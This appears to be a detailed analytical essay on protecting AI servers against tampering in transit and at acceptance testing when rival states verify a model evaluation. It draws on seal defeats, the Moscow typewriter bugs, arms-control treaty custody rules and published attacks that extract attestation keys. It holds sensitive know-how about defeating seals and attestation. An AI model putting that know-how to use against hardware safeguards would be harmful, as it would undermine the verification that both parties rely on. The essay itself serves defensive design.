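Of the two crate seals, only B's protects B against A, because A can replace its own. Likewise, only A's seal protects A against B, so each state needs a seal that it supplied and will check itself. In a comment below Appel's post, a reader proposes a similar scheme for ballot boxes, with at least three witnesses each applying a seal.

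The seal and the enclosure don't reinforce each other, because an intruder can go through either the lid or the wall. Suppose B's seal has a 70% chance of revealing an opened lid, and the enclosure a 90% chance of revealing a hole. A would go in through the lid. If the tag on the server then has its own 70% chance of revealing the intrusion, the seal and the tag both fail 9% of the time. That assumes they fail independently, which is optimistic if both rely on glitter. B would do better to use a different kind of seal on the crate, such as an anti-evidence seal whose number B keeps secret.

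False alarms matter too. If each of the 72 crate seals has a 1% chance of looking wrong for an innocent reason, there is about a 52% chance that at least one will. Bare metal plates and a good adhesive are therefore worth more effort than they might seem.

### What a seal reader must be trusted to do

Seal readers range from a camera with comparison software to an electronic box that checks an enclosure. A reader has to record the seal in front of it, compare that record with the correct reference and report the result accurately. A rigged reader could show a stored picture of the intact seal and approve a crate that someone had opened.

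The seal reader must also do nothing except read seals. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme* requires all verification equipment to be limited to its function in this way. This requirement is easier to meet in transit than in a weapons plant, because a new server holds no secrets that a camera could capture. Each state can therefore bring its own camera and compare the pictures on its own computer, so neither has to trust the other's reader. Inspectors should also look at the seal before looking at the screen.

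Electronics in the crate walls are harder to share, because one system has to serve both states. The states would probably need to develop it jointly and choose the copies at random, as with warhead detectors. Until then, plain metal walls that both sides can photograph may be better than a complex enclosure that only one side understands.

The states also need to know on the spot whether a seal has been tampered with. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verified more than 17,000 seals in 2021, cannot verify its metal cup seal in the field, NEI Magazine reports. Staff have to examine the seal after it is returned, and their judgement is fairly subjective. That delay would be dangerous for B if it loaded its questions before getting the result.

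Before using any of this, A and B should let each other's specialists attack spare crates. PNNL (2010), an American national laboratory, says that equipment for IAEA safeguards needs a favourable vulnerability assessment before deployment. It recommends involving the assessors at the design stage, which the General Physics Institute in Moscow first suggested in 1998. If the specialists find nothing wrong, the states should have someone else try, because Johnston considers an assessment that finds no vulnerabilities worthless.

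## Moving the shipment under escort by both states

Before the draw, A could not know which of the 400 servers would hold B's questions. Once the crates leave the warehouse, anyone who can read the labels can tell which servers were chosen. A saboteur can then concentrate on twenty crates, sixteen for the test site and four spares that travel with them.

Dual custody, in which neither state is ever alone with the item, is meant for transit. A seal usually can't show who opened a crate or when, but an escort can see it happen. Escorts and seals work best together, because a seal can reveal tampering that happened while an escort looked away, and an intruder has less time to work on the seal when an escort is present.

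Dual custody is weaker when it depends on constant watching. In the 2010 UK–Norway exercise, one side held the bag of seals while the other watched, so custody lapsed whenever the watchers lost sight of the bag. A storeroom with two locks, and one key for each state, tolerates lapses in attention much better, because neither state can unlock it alone even if a guard falls asleep. It makes sense to use locks wherever the crates stand still and to rely on the escorts' attention only while the crates are moving.

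### The typewriters in the Moscow embassy

In July 1984 a technician at the US National Security Agency (NSA) X-rayed a typewriter from the US embassy in Moscow and found a Soviet bug. The bug sat inside a metal bar, sensed the movements of the typing mechanism and radioed the text to a nearby listening post. Investigators found sixteen bugged typewriters, thirteen in the embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate. The earliest had arrived in a 1976 shipment.

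*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an official NSA history, concludes that Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs officials had the typewriters, before they reached the diplomats. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician could fit one in half an hour. The location is an inference because there was no custody record. The FBI tried to trace the machines through inventory records, but the State Department routinely destroyed those every two years.

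The United States has used the same opportunity. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published NSA documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. They describe staff intercepting servers and routers on their way to customers abroad, fitting them with surveillance tools, repacking them and sending them on. B would have this in mind if A were the United States and the vendor were American.

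### How the NSA shipped the replacements

The NSA found the bugs because it had replaced the embassy's electronic equipment and brought the old machines home to examine. It had to get about ten tons of new equipment into Moscow without giving the Soviets a chance to bug that too. The shipment left in May 1984, and Maneki describes the precautions:

1. Staff X-rayed each item and took it apart, to have a record for comparison when it came back.
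2. They coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering, and sealed equipment in plastic bags that nobody could replicate in the Soviet Union.
3. They wrapped the crates in burlap, which marked them as diplomatic cargo that Soviet customs could not inspect. Even the staples had microscopic markings.
4. Light sensors in the trailers recorded the dates on which anyone opened the doors.
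5. Two cleared couriers accompanied the equipment on a military flight to Frankfurt. Americans guarded it in a warehouse there until Lufthansa planes took it to Moscow in stages.
6. At the embassy, an NSA employee fitted alarms in the attic where the equipment spent the night, and ran the wires down to the Marine guards.

When the crane at the American air base broke down three hours before the flight, the team rented another one so the equipment would not have to stay there. The rental was probably worth the money, since every stop gives more people access to the cargo.

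As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with the shipment. That is encouraging, but it depends on the agency's ability to detect interference. The NSA kept the shipment's purpose secret, which A and B could not do. It was also guarding its own property against a rival, whereas A and B would each have the other's staff next to the crates.

American rules for secure embassy construction require similar care with building materials, which staff must select, ship securely and store under guard. The United States had seen the danger of weaker controls in Moscow, where it began a new embassy office building in 1979 and eventually rejected it because it was full of surveillance devices. According to the podcast Malicious Life, which draws on the work of historian Thomas R. Johnson, a Soviet state company had prefabricated large parts of the building off site without supervision.

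### What the arms-control treaties required

Treaty inspectors have long had to take their own equipment into a rival's territory, under rules that both they and the host could accept.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, between the United States and the Soviet Union, required the host to examine the inspectors' equipment at the point of entry every time it came into the country, with members of the inspection team present. The examination had to satisfy both sides that the equipment could not do anything unconnected with the inspection. Anything that failed stayed impounded until the team left. Equipment stored at the point of entry was kept in tamper-proof containers inside a secure facility, with a "dual key" system that required both sides to be present to open them.

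The 1991 START treaty went into more detail about one kind of delivery, equipment for permanent monitoring posts at the other side's missile facilities. This is the closest precedent for a shipment of servers. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol* sets out the procedure:

1. At least ten days before the plane arrived, the inspecting state sent an inventory giving the contents of each container and the weight and dimensions of each large item.
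2. The host checked the contents against the inventory, either at an airport or at the facility, as it preferred.
3. One representative of each side signed a joint inventory of what had actually arrived. Until then, the cargo stayed in storage that neither side could enter alone.
4. If the host had done its check at an airport, the inspectors normally repacked the cargo, and both sides sealed it.
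5. The inspectors could watch the cargo at every transfer from one vehicle to another.
6. At the facility, both sides examined the seals together, and the inspectors opened the containers in front of the host's escorts.

The annex let inspectors observe cargo inside a moving vehicle only if there was an unforeseen delay. On an ordinary drive, they had to rely on the seals. Seals alone seem too weak for servers, given how quickly specialists have defeated them, so B's escorts should ride with the crates.

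START also had a sensible rule for disputes. If the host's escort thought an item could do something unrelated to monitoring, and the inspectors disagreed, the two sides wrote both views in one document and each kept a copy. The item stayed impounded while diplomats or a joint commission handled the dispute. A and B could set aside a disputed crate in the same way and let the rest of the shipment continue.

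New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, used a simpler form of dual custody. Its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* allows the host to provide containers, inside the host's secure room, that carry the inspecting side's locks and seals. Representatives of both sides have to be present for anyone to reach the equipment.

None of these treaties is in force. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no bilateral nuclear arms control agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Joint Statement from High-Ranking Former Officials and Nuclear Experts Across the Globe* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included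 no steps to limit arsenals. The treaties' rules are still useful as drafts because rivals negotiated and agreed to them.

### From the warehouse to the site gate

Suppose the vendor's warehouse is in A and the test site is in a neutral country. The table shows one way to arrange the journey.

| Stage | Who can touch a crate | Who can see it | What both states sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | The vendor's loaders | Both escorts and the vendor's staff | List of crates and seals, with the time of departure |
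| Road | Nobody, unless the lorry breaks down | Both escorts, riding with the load | Log of stops and shift changes |
| Airport screening | A's screeners | Both escorts | Result for each crate |
| Aircraft hold | Loaders on the ground, nobody in flight | Both escorts until the door closes | Seals on the hold door, with times of closing and opening |
| Customs | Officers of A, then of the neutral country | Both escorts | Joint inventory, noting any crate that officers opened |
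| Overnight storage | Nobody, unless both states unlock the room | Guards from both states, at the door | Entry log, with seal checks at night and in the morning |
| Site gate | Site staff | Both escorts and the site's guards | Receipt giving the condition of every seal |

The crates' metal walls make screening difficult, because a screener who can't make out the contents on an X-ray will want to open the crate. The states could ask the screeners to come to the warehouse and check each server before its crate is closed. They could also charter a cargo plane or use a military one, which might avoid ordinary screening and let the escorts sit within sight of the load. On a passenger plane, nobody can watch the hold during the flight, so the escorts would have to see the door close, seal it and be there when it opens.

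B's eight crates need the same treatment until they reach the door of B's laboratory. Sending them first would be wise, because A might otherwise see that an altered server is on its way to B's examiners and find a reason to stop the shipment.

### Customs, export licences and ownership

Customs officers can normally open a crate whether or not B's escorts are in the room. The INF Treaty exempted inspection equipment from customs duties but still allowed customs to examine it in front of the inspectors. This approach would suit A and B, who object only to examinations held in private. The states could instead send the crates as diplomatic cargo, as the NSA did, but that fits less well because diplomatic cargo belongs to one state, and here two states have an equal claim.

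If officers open a crate, or a seal breaks on the way, the natural response is to use a spare, which gives A a way to influence the draw. If one of A's altered servers is among the spares, A can stage an accident to a clean crate and hope that the altered server replaces it. B should therefore calculate its odds as if all twenty servers were going into use. If B examines eight, A's best chance of success rises from 39% to about 44%.

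Export rules could be a bigger obstacle than customs. The servers for the site might stay under joint control in a neutral country, but the eight servers for B's laboratory, which contain 64 accelerators, would go to B permanently. If A is the United States and B is China, A would be handing over chips of a kind that Congress may soon stop NVIDIA from selling there. A would have to write an exemption into its own law or licences. It might reasonably ask B to account for the remains of each chip, to show that none ended up in a data centre.

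The states also need to settle who pays for a server that one of them rejects. Otherwise, B may hesitate to reject a doubtful crate because of the bill, and A may complain that B rejects good ones at A's expense. The simplest arrangement is probably to buy all 36 servers jointly at the draw and share the cost of any that go to waste.

### Who watches the escorts

Escorts spend days beside the crates and could tamper with them. They could also spy on the warehouse, the airport and everything along the road. The usual reply to these concerns is that each state's escorts watch the other's.

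A joint escort works well against outsiders, who have to get past two sets of guards. It works less well against A, because A's escorts won't stop A's own agents. As with the crate seals, each state can rely only on its own escorts, so it should plan as if they were the only ones guarding the crates.

Spying is easier to limit, because A can choose a route with little to see, through a civilian airport, and cover whatever it doesn't want B to see. Cameras are harder to restrict, because B needs photographs of its seals. Under the INF Treaty, the host's escorts photographed facilities at the inspectors' request, using the inspectors' camera. The camera had to produce duplicate instant prints, and each side kept one. A's escort could likewise operate B's camera in sensitive places while B's escort watched.

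Fatigue is a serious weakness. If the journey takes three days and B's escorts have a 1% chance each hour of losing sight of a crate for long enough to matter, the chance of at least one such lapse is a little over 50%. Locked storage, short journeys and regular shifts reduce this risk. B should also have its escorts work in pairs, which makes them harder to bribe or distract. (Under the INF Treaty, an inspection team could not split into groups of fewer than two.) With pairs working eight-hour shifts, B needs six people to watch one group of crates around the clock, or twelve if the crates travel in two lorries.

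A could exploit this by splitting up the shipment or outnumbering B's team. Malicious Life reports that 20 to 30 Americans oversaw 600 to 800 Soviet workers during the construction of the new Moscow embassy. The comparison is loose because a building site has far more hiding places than a lorry, but diligence could not have made up for those numbers. In the 2010 exercise, the limit on visitors split the inspectors between several buildings, and the UK-Norway Initiative found that they struggled increasingly to communicate and coordinate. It would help to require that the crates never travel in more groups than the smaller team can watch.

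A's home advantage is harder to remove, because A controls the roads, the gates and the electricity. When the NSA's equipment began arriving at the Moscow embassy, the Soviets cut power to the lift after the first day, citing maintenance, and the Americans had to carry most of the ten tons by hand. The INF Treaty and New START both left inspectors' travel to the discretion of the host's escorts and let the host refuse individual inspectors. With similar powers, A could keep B's best engineers off the lorry and then delay the lorry until the rest were exhausted.

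Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that only agreed, unambiguous procedures can reduce the risk that either side changes its behaviour. START's rule on delays is a good model because it gave the inspectors more access when something went wrong. A and B could agree that after a delay of, say, six hours, both teams examine every seal, and that after a day either state may reject the shipment without accusing the other of wrongdoing.

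B's escorts couldn't stop A's soldiers from seizing a crate, but the servers hold no secrets yet, so the escorts just need a reliable way to report the seizure before B loads its questions. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had the right to contact their embassy, but over telephones that the host provided. B could instead expect a coded message from its team every few hours, and treat a missed message like a broken seal.

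A could also withdraw its consent altogether. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, saying Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites, as Star Tribune's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires* recounts. If A sent B's escorts home halfway through the journey, B would have to treat every crate as compromised, and the states would need a new draw. To deter A from forcing a redraw, the agreement should penalize expelling the escorts as heavily as refusing to complete the draw.

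## Acceptance testing on arrival

When the escorts hand over twenty crates at the site gate, both states have signed records of the journey, but nobody has looked inside a server since the warehouse. The states then run the acceptance test, which should show whether anyone altered a server after the states tagged it and, as far as possible, whether anyone altered it earlier. Changes made after tagging are much easier to find, because both states have photographs and other records from that day. To find earlier changes, the states depend on the vendor's records and on the servers that the laboratories take apart.

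Inspectors examine a crate's seals before opening it, because opening it destroys the evidence on them. They should also learn what they can about a server while its power is off, because switching it on lets its firmware run, and malicious firmware could erase its own traces.

### How Apple accepts its own servers

The closest commercial practice is probably Apple's. The company runs some AI requests from iPhones and other devices on servers that it designed so that even its own staff cannot read the requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a server enters service:

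1. During manufacturing, staff make an inventory of the server's components and photograph them at high resolution.
2. They seal the server and activate a tamper switch.
3. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process.
4. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for keys that depend on a secret inside the server's chip.
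5. A user's device refuses to send data to any server without a valid certificate.

A and B could copy most of this. The last step is especially useful because B could set its computers to release the questions only to servers with a certificate signed by both states. Nobody could then use an untested server by mistake or because they were behind schedule.

But Apple designed the chips, the servers and the tests, so it has less reason to doubt that its reference photographs show a sound machine. It also has a less demanding goal than B would. Apple wants to make large-scale hardware attacks very expensive and likely to be discovered, and it plans for the possibility that a small one succeeds by routing requests so that an attacker who controls one server can't choose whose data reaches it. This works well for a large number of users with unrelated secrets, but it would do little for B, whose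 single set of questions will all go to the same sixteen servers.

### New hardware for the internet's master key

The internet's address system relies on a master signing key, which its operators keep in hardware security modules, small computers built to hold keys and resist tampering. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) required staff to test a new module in the secure room where they hold key ceremonies, with a witness present. They had to check the module's serial number and the tamper-evident bag it came in, and were supposed to compare the serial numbers of both with information that the manufacturer had sent separately. Afterwards they had to put the module in fresh tamper-evident packaging, log the packaging's serial numbers and lock the module away.

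Thales' *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment*, a checklist from a maker of such modules, likewise includes a check that the buyer received the serial numbers before the product arrived. Someone who swaps a module in transit can also swap the packing list, but will find it harder to change a message the buyer already has. For the same reason, B should send its reference images to the site by its own route, not in the lorry with the crates.

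IANA's operators also had an advantage that A and B lack. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) describes a plan for staff to generate a new master key on the new modules after delivery, so nobody in the supply chain could have copied it beforehand, although a rigged module could still have generated a weak key. An AI server's attestation key usually exists before the buyer receives the machine, so someone in the supply chain could copy it first.

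ICANN's new module lacks the old model's active tamper monitoring, which detects an intrusion and wipes the keys even when the module is switched off. ICANN accepted this partly because the monitoring depends on long-life batteries, which can be a single point of failure, and partly because staff would respond to a break-in the same way with either model. A and B could similarly reject any server that someone may have accessed unsupervised, whatever the tests show.

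The 2022 procedure would not satisfy B as it stands, because it put a lot of trust in the manufacturer and required no outsiders at the acceptance test. Signing with the master key required three representatives of the wider internet community to attend. Requiring outsiders only at signing may be sensible for an organization that trusts its supplier, but A and B each need their own staff at both stages.

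### Checks with the power off

Inspectors begin with the crate seals and walls, then check the tag across the server's lid against the images from the warehouse. If these match, the crate probably contains the same server, unopened. But Johnston's tests showed that seals can be weaker evidence than this implies, so the inspectors should then check the server itself.

Weighing a server is quick and harmless but reveals little beyond a missing part or a crude substitute. A server with eight accelerators can weigh more than 100 kilograms, while an added component may weigh less than a gram, and two untampered servers may differ by more than that. Weighing is more useful for single boards and power supplies, because they are much lighter.

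Photographs of the boards reveal parts that have visibly been added or replaced, but they would miss a doctored chip in an ordinary package. X-rays can show something hidden inside a connector or a power supply, as one did with the bug in the Moscow typewriter. Thick metal heat sinks block much of the view in an assembled server, so inspectors may have to remove some parts and X-ray them separately. They should also keep the dose low, because too much radiation can corrupt stored data.

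Inspectors need to compare all of these images with a baseline. Warehouse images of the same server reveal changes made since it was tagged. Images of a reference unit that B bought anonymously may reveal changes made before tagging, but they will also show more differences that are just harmless variation between production lots.

The next step is an inventory of boards, memory modules and serial numbers. If each server has eight accelerators and, say, 32 memory modules, the sixteen servers contain 640 of these parts alone. An inventory catches a part that doesn't belong, but a counterfeiter can print a genuine serial number on a fake module. The particle tags on the major boards are stronger evidence, and tagging the memory modules too would be worthwhile.

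### Who signs the parts list

Manufacturers can automate much of the inventory with a platform certificate, a signed list of a computer's parts. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) describes how it works. The manufacturer creates the certificate during production and ties it to one model and serial number. When the machine arrives, the buyer's software checks the signature and compares the list with the parts in the machine.

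The NSA wants every organization to run this test on each computer it receives. The test should also check that the machine has a working Trusted Platform Module (a small security chip) and that Secure Boot is on, so that the machine starts only approved software. Buyers should consider testing on an isolated network, in case the machine is already compromised, and should return any machine that fails. They can test a random selection while they automate the process.

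The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with manufacturers to demonstrate such tests in practice, in its guide SP 1800-34. According to a NIST draft (2022), the method relies on vendors storing information inside each device, which buyers then validate with commercial and open-source tools. That is reasonable for a bank that mainly fears counterfeits, but B would be checking the vendor's product against information supplied by that same vendor.

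The manufacturer holds the key that signs the certificate. If A's agencies can use that key, they can replace a part and sign a new list that includes the replacement. Resellers who change a machine's parts sign a supplement called a delta certificate, so the agencies can abuse a reseller's key in a similar way. A small reseller may be easier to infiltrate than a large manufacturer.

The comparison also covers only parts that software can identify. A hardware bug that the server cannot detect would not appear in the certificate or the software's list. A fake part that reports a genuine part's serial number could pass as well. The NSA's guide anticipates drives, memory and network cards that prove their identity with their own keys. Such parts would be harder to fake, and B might trust the keys more if some of the part makers were outside A's control.

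A and B can make platform certificates more useful with little extra work. If both states sign a hash of all 36 certificates at the draw, nobody can later replace a certificate without detection. They could also reject any server with a delta certificate, since servers straight from the manufacturer's stock should not need one. One of the free tools for checking certificates comes from the NSA. If A is the United States, B may not want to run it, but the source code is public, so B can study the code or write its own tool.

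### Reading the firmware

Inspectors can start a server and have it report hashes of its own firmware, or they can connect a reader to the memory chips and copy the firmware while the server is off. Self-reporting is quick and covers many components, but it is reliable only if the first code that runs has not been tampered with. Direct reading is slower and cannot reach code burned into a processor. Inspectors should read the chips first and then compare the results with the server's own report, because a mismatch would be strong evidence of tampering.

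They then compare the hashes with the vendor's signed list. A match shows that the server runs the vendor's firmware and that nobody has changed it without the vendor's help, but not that the firmware is free of backdoors. B should therefore also compare the hashes with those from its anonymously bought servers, to find out whether the vendor has prepared special firmware for this stock.

### What attestation can contribute

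After reading the firmware, the inspectors switch the server on and request attestations (signed statements of identity and software) from its processors and accelerators. If the states recorded each chip's public key at the warehouse, a valid signature from a chip whose key was not recorded would reveal a substitution. To record the keys, the states would have to switch on all 36 servers at the warehouse after reading their firmware, which might add a few days.

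The signatures need checking, and engineers often do this through the vendors' own services. When the security firm CENSUS evaluated cloud servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators, it used attestation services run by those two companies. B should not have to ask a company in A, over the internet, whether A's servers are genuine. Both states could instead obtain the vendors' public root keys and a recent list of revoked keys in advance, then check the signatures offline.

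Physical tampering is a more serious problem. Since 2024, academic researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with access to a server can undermine attestation by tampering with the path between the processor and its memory. BadRAM (2024) broke protections on AMD processors with cheap equipment, and AMD responded with firmware updates. TEE.fail (2025) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems, and showed that the stolen keys could undermine the protection of work on NVIDIA accelerators.

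Intel and AMD replied to the 2025 work that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. This is a fair answer to a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards. But for A and B, relying on attestation in the acceptance test would be circular, because the test is supposed to establish that nobody has physically altered the server, and attestation assumes this.

Apple has also decided not to depend on attestation by a single vendor. In 2026 it extended its service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors, NVIDIA accelerators and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company does not rely solely on confidential computing there. Apple records all the hardware in an append-only ledger and, for components that could leak user data, bases software attestation on at least two independent vendors. Attestation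 by two vendors would help B against a single stolen key, but much less against an order from A's government, because all of these companies are American.

Attestation can therefore show that a server runs the agreed software on a chip whose key the states recorded. It would catch outdated firmware, the wrong configuration and most careless substitutions. A failed attestation should be enough to reject a server, but a valid one should not be enough to accept it. To rule out additions near the memory, inspectors have to look at the modules and their sockets. (The accelerators' own fast memory usually sits inside the chip package, where adding something is much harder.)

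### Running the server

Performance tests come last because they exercise the whole machine. The states could run a public model with the same inputs on every server and compare the answers, speed and power use. The comparison would expose a server that has a disabled accelerator or a slow memory module, or that always changes certain answers. A server with Tolk's "hidden switch" would still pass if the switch were off during the tests.

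Electrical measurements can sometimes find an extra component, because it needs power or changes how a circuit responds. But a small bug may use only a few thousandths of a watt, which is hard to detect in a server like this that can draw several kilowatts. Engineers would do better to measure individual boards and cables with the server off, and compare the results with those from the warehouse.

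American export rules already require an outside laboratory to test the performance of some chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, the government decides case by case whether exporters may sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. Before any shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips do not exceed the performance stated in the application. The laboratory checks processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of connections to other chips. It may test a representative sample if it chooses the sample itself.

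The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that this testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule does not require the laboratory to look for tampering or backdoors. It is meant to stop A's companies from selling chips that are too powerful, whereas B wants to know whether the chips have been compromised. The rule also requires the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States and to test the chips there. For China, the test therefore adds another place where Americans hold the hardware with no Chinese witness present.

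The independence requirements are still worth borrowing. The laboratory must not have a financial stake in the exporter or the customer, or benefit from the sale beyond its fee. A and B could apply similar conditions to a laboratory in a neutral country, with observers from both sides. However, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that NVIDIA had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, so there may be little practical experience to learn from.

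A second American rule could affect the test site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced restrictions on remote use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries. If B is China and its staff send questions to servers in a neutral country, the states may need an explicit exemption.

### Comparing with the servers that the laboratories open

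Most of the checks so far compare a server with its earlier record, so they work best against tampering in transit. B is more worried about tampering before the draw. In the earlier example, B put the chance that a server arrived altered at 24%, of which 20 percentage points came from before custody and four from the journey.

Suppose the acceptance test catches 90% of alterations made in transit but only 20% of earlier ones, and fails 2% of unaltered servers. A pass would raise B's confidence that a server is unaltered from 76% to about 82%. If the test caught 80% of earlier alterations instead, a pass would raise it to about 94%. B would therefore gain more from better tests for earlier alterations than from perfecting the comparison with the warehouse record.

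B's eight laboratory servers can help improve those tests. Before taking them apart, B should put them through the same weighing, X-rays, firmware checks and electrical measurements as the servers at the site. Once its engineers have seen what is inside, they will know which readings to expect from a sound machine. If they find a suspicious component behind a connector, the inspectors can look in the same place on all sixteen installed servers. B could also alter one of its anonymously bought servers to see whether the acceptance test catches the change.

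However, eight servers are too few to define a normal range. If the states fail every server whose reading falls outside the range of the eight, a sound server has a 2 in 9 chance (22%) of failing each measurement, because it is one of nine similar servers that are equally likely to have the highest reading and equally likely to have the lowest. Readings from all 36 servers would give a better range, as long as nobody had altered most of them.

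Like the draw, these comparisons can't reveal an alteration that all 400 servers share, so B still needs its outside reference copies.

### Instruments that could alter a server

One state supplies each instrument in the acceptance test, and the other has to tolerate its use. A firmware reader can also write to the firmware. A test cable can carry a hidden chip, and a technician replacing a memory module can fit a doctored one. In 2009, Luvania had to use Torland's equipment without authenticating it, but nobody expected a detector to sabotage the bomb.

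Instruments could also record secrets, though there are few to record before the weights and questions arrive. An instrument that extracted a chip's secret key could make later attestations worthless. Detailed recordings of a machine's power use could help someone eavesdrop on it during the real test.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test before loading secrets | Instruments that record weights or questions | Instruments that leave something behind |
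| Choose instruments at random | A few rigged copies | A flaw in every copy |
| Start with passive measurements | Changes to a server that would later fail anyway | Anything visible only through contact or with the power on |
| Create reference values jointly | Records that the vendor or one state changes later | Alterations already present when the states made the record |

The states should always test the servers before loading any secrets, because doing so adds almost no work. This rule also means that no instrument should touch a server once secrets are loaded. If a server breaks down during the model test, the states should take it out of use instead of letting a technician diagnose it.

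Random choice works better for instruments than for servers, because firmware readers and cables are cheap and the states need only one of each. Suppose A supplies twenty readers, the states draw one to use on every server, and B takes ten of the others apart. If B can recognize a rigged reader, A does best by rigging only one, which has a 5% chance of being drawn for use. In the server draw, A's best chance was 39%. The method would be expensive for X-ray machines, but these can stay at a distance from the server and don't need a data connection to it.

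The rule of taking passive measurements first mainly governs the order of testing. For these measurements, each state can bring its own cameras and scales and ignore the other's results. When an instrument has to connect electrically to the hardware, one jointly chosen instrument is better than two private ones, because each private instrument gives its owner an opportunity to tamper. Both states can watch the shared instrument, record everything it sends and receives, and lock it away between uses.

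Jointly created reference values do the most to reduce dependence on the vendor. A photograph that both states took in the warehouse, or a firmware hash that both read directly from the chip, does not rely on the vendor's honesty. But if the server had already been altered when the states recorded these values, a match on arrival will not reveal the alteration. B should file the joint values separately from the vendor's, so that it knows which conclusions would no longer hold if the vendor were dishonest.

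### A pass/fail protocol for the sixteen servers

In the invented example, the states could test all twenty crates at the site, including the four spares, and accept sixteen servers. They would write every limit into the agreement before the draw. In the table, "Replace" means a spare takes the server's place, and "Halt" means no server goes into use until the states agree on an explanation.

| Stage | A server passes if | Otherwise |
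|---|---|---|
| 1. Crate, still closed | Both seals and the enclosure match their warehouse records | Replace, or halt if two or more crates fail |
| 2. Server, still closed | The lid tag, serial number, weight and outside photographs match | Halt |
| 3. Server open, power off | All tags and parts match, and photographs and X-rays show nothing extra | Halt |
| 4. Firmware, power off | Every hash matches the warehouse record and the vendor's list | Halt |
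| 5. Attestation, on an isolated network | The signatures come from the recorded chips and agree with stage 4 | Replace if a chip is dead, otherwise halt |
| 6. Performance and electrical tests | Answers match those of the other servers, and readings stay within the limits | Repeat once, then replace |
| 7. Laboratory reports | Neither state has found an alteration in its eight servers | Halt |
| 8. Last look before loading | Seals applied after stage 6 are intact | Return to stage 2 |

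The stages treat failures differently because the likely causes differ. A slow accelerator is probably faulty, but a board with the wrong tag is hard to explain innocently. If someone replaced one board, the other servers are suspect too.

Stage 6 needs a second attempt because false alarms are likely across so many measurements. If the inspectors take 50 readings on each of twenty servers, and each reading on a sound server has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding its limit, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating the reading with another unit of the same instrument should rule out most of these.

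If a joint team needs a day per server for the first six stages, it will finish in about four working weeks. B's laboratory may well need longer, so the team reseals the accepted servers and puts them in the room with two locks, much as IANA repacks its modules.

Each state could also reject one server without giving a reason, much as lawyers in some countries can dismiss a juror. This would let B act on something it may have noticed without revealing the method it used. The limit of one stops either state from using rejections to block the test. Spares should go into use in the order fixed by the draw, so that a state that rejects a server cannot choose the replacement.

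Four spares should be enough. If each server has a 5% chance of failing for an innocent reason, the chance of having fewer than sixteen left is about 0.3%, or 6% if each state also uses its free rejection. When sixteen servers have passed all eight stages, both states sign a certificate for each one, listing its chips' public keys and its firmware hashes. A then encrypts the weights, and B encrypts the questions, so that only those sixteen servers can decrypt them.

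## Where substitution or tampering can still enter

Even if both states have signed certificates for all sixteen servers, one of the servers could still be altered. The table lists the check that would probably reveal each kind of alteration, or "None" if no check covers it.

| Kind of alteration | When someone could make it | Who could make it | Check that would probably reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
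| Whole server swapped | After tagging | Escorts, freight staff or site staff | Lid and board tags, and the chips' recorded keys |
| Part swapped after tagging | Transit, storage or the acceptance test | Escorts or technicians | Board tags and warehouse photographs |
| Part added after tagging | Transit, storage or the acceptance test | Escorts or technicians | X-rays and photographs, compared with those from the warehouse |
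| Part swapped or added before tagging, in some servers | Board assembly or the vendor's warehouse | Vendor's staff, suppliers or agents of either state | Laboratory examination, if the draw sends an altered server there |
| Firmware changed without the vendor's help | Any time before acceptance | Anyone with brief access to a server | Hashes of the firmware, read directly from the memory chips |
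| Firmware changed by the vendor, in this stock only | Before the draw | The vendor, perhaps under orders | Comparison with anonymously bought servers |
| Firmware changed by the vendor, for every customer | Before the draw, or in a later update | The vendor, perhaps under orders | **None** |
| Flaw built into every chip | Design or fabrication | The designer, the foundry or a government with influence over them | **None**, unless examiners recognize it in the design |
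| Chip's secret key copied | Manufacture | Whoever creates or stores the keys | **None** |

Everything in the "None" rows except later updates happens before the draw, so better guarding in transit would not help. The protection in the laboratory row is also weaker than it looks, because B's eight servers may well not include an altered one.

The other rows are more reassuring, but only if staff carry out each check as written and nobody is alone with a server between checks. A recent exercise shows how easily these conditions can fail.

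### An unsealed container in the wrong room

In April 2022 experts from eleven countries rehearsed the dismantlement of a warhead in Jülich, Germany. The German Federal Foreign Office and French Ministry of Europe and Foreign Affairs' *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes how custody broke down soon after the dismantlement. The procedure told the teams to seal the container of simulated plutonium at once, in the room where they had dismantled the warhead. Instead, this happened:

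1. The teams dealt with the other containers first.
2. The hosts wrongly thought that they needed a terminal in another room to apply the seal, and proposed moving the container there. The inspectors on the spot agreed without consulting their team leader.
3. The container went, unsealed, into a room that nobody had checked for hidden material, on a cart that nobody had checked either.
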